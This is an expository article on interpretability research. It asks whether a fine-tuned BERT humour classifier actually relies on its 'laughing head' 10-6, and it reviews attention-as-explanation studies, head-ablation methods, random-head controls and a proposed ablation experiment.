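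The positions of the heads would help check the method. Even if every matching head were in layer 10, only about two of the 25 should be in position six by chance. The experiment could also show why one head becomes the specialist. Within a single pre-trained model, the same head may become the specialist every time, which leaves only one case to study. With 25 models, researchers could rank each model's heads by their attention to the funny word before fine-tuning and see whether the eventual specialist usually ranked near the top.

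## Do the model's decisions depend on the head?

Head 10-6 could attend to the funny word in every headline and still have no influence on the label. Attention maps can show that a head follows a feature, but not whether the model uses the head. To test that, researchers have to interfere with the model and see whether its decisions change.

### Hiding the funny word

The researchers behind *Laughing Heads* did interfere, but with the headlines and not with the head. They hid each word of each test headline in turn and checked whether BERT-1S changed its label. These are the shares of decisions that changed:

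| | Hiding the part the player changed | Hiding another token |
|---|---|---|
| Funny headline | 24.0% | 13.4% |
| Serious headline | 6.2% | 9.5% |

The difference is highly significant for funny headlines (p below 10⁻⁶) but not significant for serious ones.

Part of the gap in the first row could arise because the modified token is usually a noun, while the other tokens include words like "of" and "the", which a model can lose without much effect. The serious headlines help check this, because the replacement token is usually a noun in the same position, and hiding it changed no more decisions than hiding other words. The contrast used earlier for attention is (24.0 − 13.4) − (6.2 − 9.5) = 13.9 points here. The serious headlines are a limited check, though, because hiding a word can easily remove a joke but will rarely create one, so few of their decisions could have changed whichever word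 was hidden.

Most decisions on funny headlines stayed the same when the funny word was hidden, but BERT-1S had already labelled some of these headlines "serious". If it correctly labels about 64.5% of funny headlines, the same as its overall accuracy, then hiding the word changed a little over a third of its correct decisions. In the rest, the model still labelled the headline "funny" without the word that a player had to change to make it serious.

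*Laughing Heads* concludes that the model has to some extent learned where the humour is. That seems fair, but the result doesn't show that the model's decisions depend on head 10-6, because hiding a word removes it from the input of all 144 heads. Any of them could have been responsible for the change in the label. It would help to run the same test on RoBERTa, which has no laughing head but is about as accurate. If hiding the funny word changed just as many of RoBERTa's decisions, the result for BERT-1S would be no evidence that its specialised head matters.

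The direct test is to disable the head. *Laughing Heads* does not do this, and no later study appears to have done it either.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers were already arguing about what attention weights can explain. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) studied classifiers built on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a text word by word. The LSTM produces a vector for each word, and a single attention layer computes a weighted average of these vectors, which the classifier uses to make its prediction. Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different predictions.

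Neither was generally true. One of their measures was how much the prediction changed when they left a word out, which is close to the masking test above. On film reviews, the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between this measure and attention was only about 0.3. Randomly shuffling the attention weights often made little difference to the output. They also searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01, and often found some that were almost completely different. For one negative review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative ones highlighted "was", but the model gave the same probability that the review was negative.

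A likely reason is that an LSTM mixes information between positions before the attention layer, so the vector at "was" also carries information about "waste". By layer 10, BERT's vectors are mixed too. When Jain and Wallace used a simpler network that processes each word separately, attention agreed much better with a gradient-based measure of importance (about 0.65 to 0.69 on film reviews, against 0.37 to 0.40 for the LSTM).

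The one exception was hospital notes from patients with diabetes, where changing the attention did change the prediction, probably because a few words reliably indicate the diagnosis. The same might be true of a joke that depends on a single word.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, raised two main objections. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them all. And the existence of a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, which can all be adapted to head 10-6:

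| Test for an LSTM | Equivalent for head 10-6 | Done in *Laughing Heads*? |
|---|---|---|
| Give all words equal weight | Make the head attend equally to all tokens | No |
| Train with new seeds | Repeat the fine-tuning | Yes, without figures |
| Use the weights in a simpler model | Classify headlines from separate word vectors, weighted by the head's attention | No |
| Train a model to give the same predictions with different attention | Fine-tune a copy in which the head must attend elsewhere | No |

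Their results on long film reviews partly supported both sides. Equal weights lowered the LSTM's F1 score only from .902 to .879, so attention was not contributing much. But the trained weights helped a simpler model that processed each word in isolation. That model scored .905 with them, .888 with weights it learned itself and .863 with equal weights. The fourth test produced a model that scored .905 even though its attention differed from the original's by 0.615 nats on average, close to the maximum of 0.69. But when the simpler model used this second set of weights, it scored only .700.

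So the LSTM's attention picked out words that do indicate the sentiment, but another model could make nearly the same predictions with very different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation one wants. A plausible explanation makes sense to people, as the laughing head certainly does, while a faithful one describes how the model reached its decision.

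As *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out, this debate was mostly about classifiers with a single attention mechanism. All the information in such a model passes through the weights under study. In BERT, it can pass through many combinations of 144 heads, so there is even less reason to assume that the weights of one head explain a decision.

### How far the comparison with frozen BERT goes

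*Laughing Heads* acknowledges Jain and Wallace's warning. It responds that the researchers followed Wiegreffe and Pinter's recommendations by always comparing fine-tuned models with BERT before fine-tuning. In these comparisons, they found changes that, in the paper's words, "enable" the model to do better than chance.

The comparison is useful, but it shows that head 10-6 came to attend strongly to funny words during fine-tuning, not that the model's decisions depend on the head. None of the four tests compares a model before and after fine-tuning. Wiegreffe and Pinter did freeze weights, but these were the attention weights of a trained model, which they then used in a simpler one.

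The word "enable" also goes beyond the evidence. The new behaviour of head 10-6 appeared along with the gain in accuracy, but so did every other change that fine-tuning made to the model, so the head might have caused most of the gain or none of it.

The researchers could partly check this without new training, because the masking test covers every word in every test headline and head 10-6 gives each of those words an attention weight. They could test whether the words that the head attends to most are also the ones whose removal changes the label, much as Jain and Wallace did. A weak relationship would be evidence that the decisions don't depend on the head, but a strong one wouldn't prove that they do, because an obvious joke could attract the head's attention and affect the decision by separate routes.

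### A large weight on a short vector

As in the earlier example where "dog" had a value of (0, 0), a token can receive most of a head's attention and contribute nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, measured how often this matters in BERT. They rewrote a head's contribution to token i as

y_i = a_i1 f_1 + … + a_in f_n

where f_j is the value vector of token j after the head's output matrix has converted it back to 768 numbers. The size of token j's contribution is then a_ij multiplied by the length of f_j.

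In an invented example, a head gives [SEP] a weight of 0.60 and the funny word 0.20. If the vector of [SEP] has length 0.5 and the funny word's has length 4, multiplying weight by length gives contributions of 0.30 and 0.80. The attention map shows [SEP] as three times as important, but the funny word affects the output more.

Kobayashi and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in BERT before fine-tuning, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. For [SEP], the rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69, so [SEP] tokens that received more attention tended to have shorter vectors. This supports the idea that attending to [SEP] effectively does nothing. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

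This is fairly encouraging for the laughing head, because BERT does not generally cancel out a large weight on an ordinary word. Funny words may contribute even more than their attention suggests, because rarer words had longer vectors (a correlation of 0.75 with frequency rank) and the funny word may often be rarer than "new" or "opens". These results may not hold for head 10-6 after fine-tuning, which changes value vectors too.

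The 37% test could use these products in place of attention weights. Kobayashi and colleagues did something similar with a translation model and matched words to their translations more accurately than with the weights alone. But a long vector may still have no influence on the model's decision, because it can point in a direction that later layers don't use, so this analysis can't replace disabling the head.

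### Ways to disable a head

Disabling a head means replacing its output with something else, and the choice of replacement affects the result. In the "mayor bites dog" example, the head's output for "bites" was (7.6, 9.1). Researchers have several options:

- Setting the output to zero gives (0, 0). This removes everything the head contributes, including any constant part that later layers have come to expect. Accuracy may then fall because the input to those layers is unusual, even if the head carried no information about the joke.
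- Making attention equal gives the plain average of the three value vectors, (6.7, 6.7). The head still passes on information but no longer selects any word.
- Using the head's average output over many texts keeps the constant part and removes whatever varies from text to text.

Equal attention is a poor way to disable a head that usually attends to [SEP]. Such a head normally adds very little, but with equal attention it would add a blend of every word in the headline. For head 10-6, replacing the output with its average seems best, with separate averages for [CLS], [SEP] and ordinary words. If the other two methods gave similar results, the conclusion would not depend on the choice of method.

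Paired headlines allow a more precise method called activation patching. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as running a model on two inputs that differ by a minimal edit, then replacing one component's output on the first input with its output on the second. For humour, researchers would run BERT-1S on "City opens new art jail" and replace only head 10-6's output with the one it produces for "City opens new art museum". A large drop in the score for "funny" would show that the decision depends on what this head does differently when the joke is present. They could also use the head's output from the funny headline while running the model on the serious one, to see whether the model then labels the serious headline as funny. Both versions need pairs with the same number of tokens, as did the earlier comparison of attention maps.

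### Heads that follow a feature without mattering

Kovaleva and colleagues disabled BERT's heads one at a time after fine-tuning, by making each one attend equally to every token. Disabling some heads hurt performance, but on every task there was at least one head that the model did better without. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 to 1.2 points across tasks. Disabling all 12 heads in the first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a small dataset for testing whether one sentence follows from another.

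These gains are probably exaggerated. The best of 144 results is partly luck when the head is chosen and scored on the same data. RTE also has only 277 validation examples, so a 3.2-point gain is only about nine examples. But on two of the tasks, disabling a random head helped on average, which selection can't explain, so it seems that many heads are at least dispensable.

They also tested the two heads that seemed to link a word like "agitated" to the person it describes. Disabling either did not lower accuracy on any task, whereas heads 4-1 and 2-12, described earlier, did matter. A clear attention pattern was therefore not enough to predict whether a head mattered.

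There is more reason to think the model's decisions depend on head 10-6 than on those two heads. They had their pattern before fine-tuning, and the tasks may not have required it. Head 10-6 acquired its pattern while BERT was learning to detect humour, and from the gradient formula we would expect attention to grow where it reduces the loss. But that only means the head was useful at some point during training. Other parts of the model may since have learned to do the same job.

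### How the rest of the model can compensate

A model may use a head and still make the same decisions without it. Each layer of BERT adds its heads' outputs to the vectors it received, so the vector of "jail" reaches layer 11 even if head 10-6 is removed. A head in layer 11 or 12 can attend to "jail" directly. Another head in layer 10 might pass on much the same information. Later heads can also shift their attention when head 10-6 is removed, since their queries and keys depend on what earlier layers produce.

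*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) found that removing all but the best of the twelve heads in any one layer of BERT had little effect on accuracy. On MNLI, a larger task of the same kind as RTE, accuracy never fell by as much as one percentage point, and it rose by 0.07 points when the layer was layer 10. None of these changes was statistically significant. A translation model was less robust. Keeping only the best head in its last layer of attention from the translation to the original text lowered its score on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, by almost 19 points.

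Disabling heads together can reveal what disabling them separately hides. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, trained a small language model to recall a code word mentioned earlier in a text, and identified four heads in the first layer that attend to it. Setting their outputs to zero had these effects:

| Heads disabled | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | – |
| First of the four | 83.1% | 1.2 |
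| Second | 80.7% | 3.6 |
| Third | 77.2% | 7.1 |
| Fourth | 59.6% | 24.7 |
| All four | 15.1% | 69.2 |
| Four other heads in the same layer | 84.7% | −0.4 |

The four separate losses add up to 36.6 points, but the joint loss is 69.2. Testing only the first head would have suggested that it hardly matters. So if disabling head 10-6 had no effect, this would show only that BERT-1S can perform as well without it, not that the model doesn't use it.

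### Random heads as controls

A drop in accuracy is just as hard to interpret on its own, because disabling any head might cause one. Researchers therefore compare the chosen heads with random ones. For example, Yang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bias A-head?*, looked for heads in BERT-base that contribute to gender stereotypes. They first used minimal pairs, much as the humour researchers did. In the heads they suspected, "emotional" gave more attention to "women" in one sentence than to "men" in an otherwise identical one. When they disabled the three most suspect heads, the model's score on a test of stereotyped associations fell from 1.35 to 1.21. With three random heads disabled instead, it was 1.36. Performance on GLUE hardly changed.

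The heads had been chosen using the same stereotype score, so some reduction was to be expected. On a second measure, disabling the top ten heads lowered the association of women with arts rather than maths from 1.23 to 0.86, but did not reduce the other two associations tested. Head 10-6 doesn't have the problem of being selected and tested on the same score, because the researchers chose it for its attention and not for its effect on the labels.

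Random heads should come from the same layers as the chosen ones, since some layers matter more than others. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) compared each chosen set with ten random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer but included none of the chosen heads. They looked for heads in the language model Mistral-7B that help produce country names. Interfering with eight of these, 0.8% of the model's heads, clearly reduced its performance on questions whose answer is a country. Performance on other questions declined more slowly, and interfering with the random sets had no significant effect. This design tests whether the chosen heads matter more than other heads, and whether they matter more for this subject than for others.

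In a second experiment, Basile and colleagues reversed the sign of the outputs of 32 heads associated with offensive language. The number of toxic responses fell to 66% of the original on one set of prompts and 49% on another. With random heads, the medians were 113% and 95%. Reversing a head's output changes the model's internal state by twice as much as setting the output to zero, and pushes the state in the opposite direction to the head's normal effect. The results therefore show that these heads can steer the model, but do not quite show that it normally depends on them.

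Xu normally tested only one random set of heads, but in one case the result was badly misleading. Pythia 1B continued a repeated pattern correctly in 4.05% of cases. Disabling one random set of heads raised this to 36.05%, which might have looked like an important discovery. Eight more random sets gave an average of 8.02%, with results from 0.65% to 28.30%. In OLMo 1B, the same eight-set check gave results between 0.75% and 1.95%, so a single set would have been fine for that model.

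Xu recommends at least five sets when the effect of a random set is large or goes in an unexpected direction, and considers one sufficient otherwise. But a single set can give a result near the baseline by luck and hide how much the results vary, so several sets are safer whenever a model takes little compute to run. For single heads in BERT-base, researchers can test every other head instead of sampling.

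### The missing experiment

The experiment would disable head 10-6 in the existing BERT-1S and measure the model's accuracy on the 3,734 test headlines. It would then do the same for each of the other 143 heads. This would require about 538,000 headline classifications and no new training.

The masking test suggests that disabling head 10-6 might change up to 24% of decisions on funny headlines, if the funny word affected the decision only through that head. Since these headlines are half of the test set, accuracy could fall by as much as 12 points. Some of the 24% is probably the effect of having a gap in the headline. Subtracting the 13.4% for other words leaves a fall of about 5 points. The fall would be smaller still if the head carries only part of the word's influence.

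The test set is large enough to detect such effects. With an accuracy of .645, the standard error is

√(0.645 × 0.355 / 3,734) = 0.0078

or about 0.8 percentage points. The comparison is more precise than this, because the same headlines are used with and without the head, and only those whose label changes matter. Suppose that 131 headlines go from right to wrong and 56 from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by 75/3,734, or 2.0 points, and the standard error of this loss is roughly √187/3,734, or 0.4 points. Repeated satirical headlines in the test set would make the true error somewhat larger.

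The possible outcomes would mean different things:

| Loss without head 10-6 | Loss without other heads | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Several points | Near zero | The model depends on head 10-6 in particular |
| Several points | Similar for many heads | The model is sensitive to any damage |
| Near zero | Several points for a few heads | The model depends on heads that the attention grids did not single out |
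| Near zero | Near zero | Other parts of the model can compensate, or no single head matters much |

If head 10-6 were no different from the others, it would have only a 1 in 144 chance of causing the largest loss. This test is fair because, unlike in the earlier example, the heads are not ranked by the score used to choose them. It also helps to look separately at the other 11 heads of layer 10, because they show what is normal for that layer.

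Overall accuracy could hide an effect. Without the head, BERT-1S might label more headlines as serious, losing 10 points of accuracy on funny headlines and gaining 8 on serious ones, so overall accuracy would fall by only one point. The researchers should therefore report accuracy separately for funny and serious headlines, and also count how often the funny headline in a pair gets a higher "funny" score than the serious one. That count would not change if all scores fell by the same amount.

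If disabling head 10-6 barely lowered accuracy, the next test would be to disable it together with each other head in turn. If disabling a pair lowered accuracy much more than disabling the two heads separately, that would suggest a backup, as in Xu's model. Disabling all of layer 10 would show how much accuracy depends on that layer. If disabling head 10-6 raised accuracy by more than disabling other heads typically does, the head would be doing harm, even though it attends to the right word.

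Repeating the masking test with head 10-6 disabled would show whether the funny word influences decisions through that head. With the head active, hiding the funny word changes the model's decision 10.6 percentage points more often than hiding another word. If this gap nearly disappeared without the head, most of the funny word's extra influence must pass through it. If the gap stayed at about 10 points, the model would be getting the information another way.

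Researchers should do all of this in several fine-tuning runs, because a head's importance can vary between seeds even if its attention does not. With ten runs, they could also check whether removing head 10-6 hurts performance most in the runs where it finds the funny word most often.
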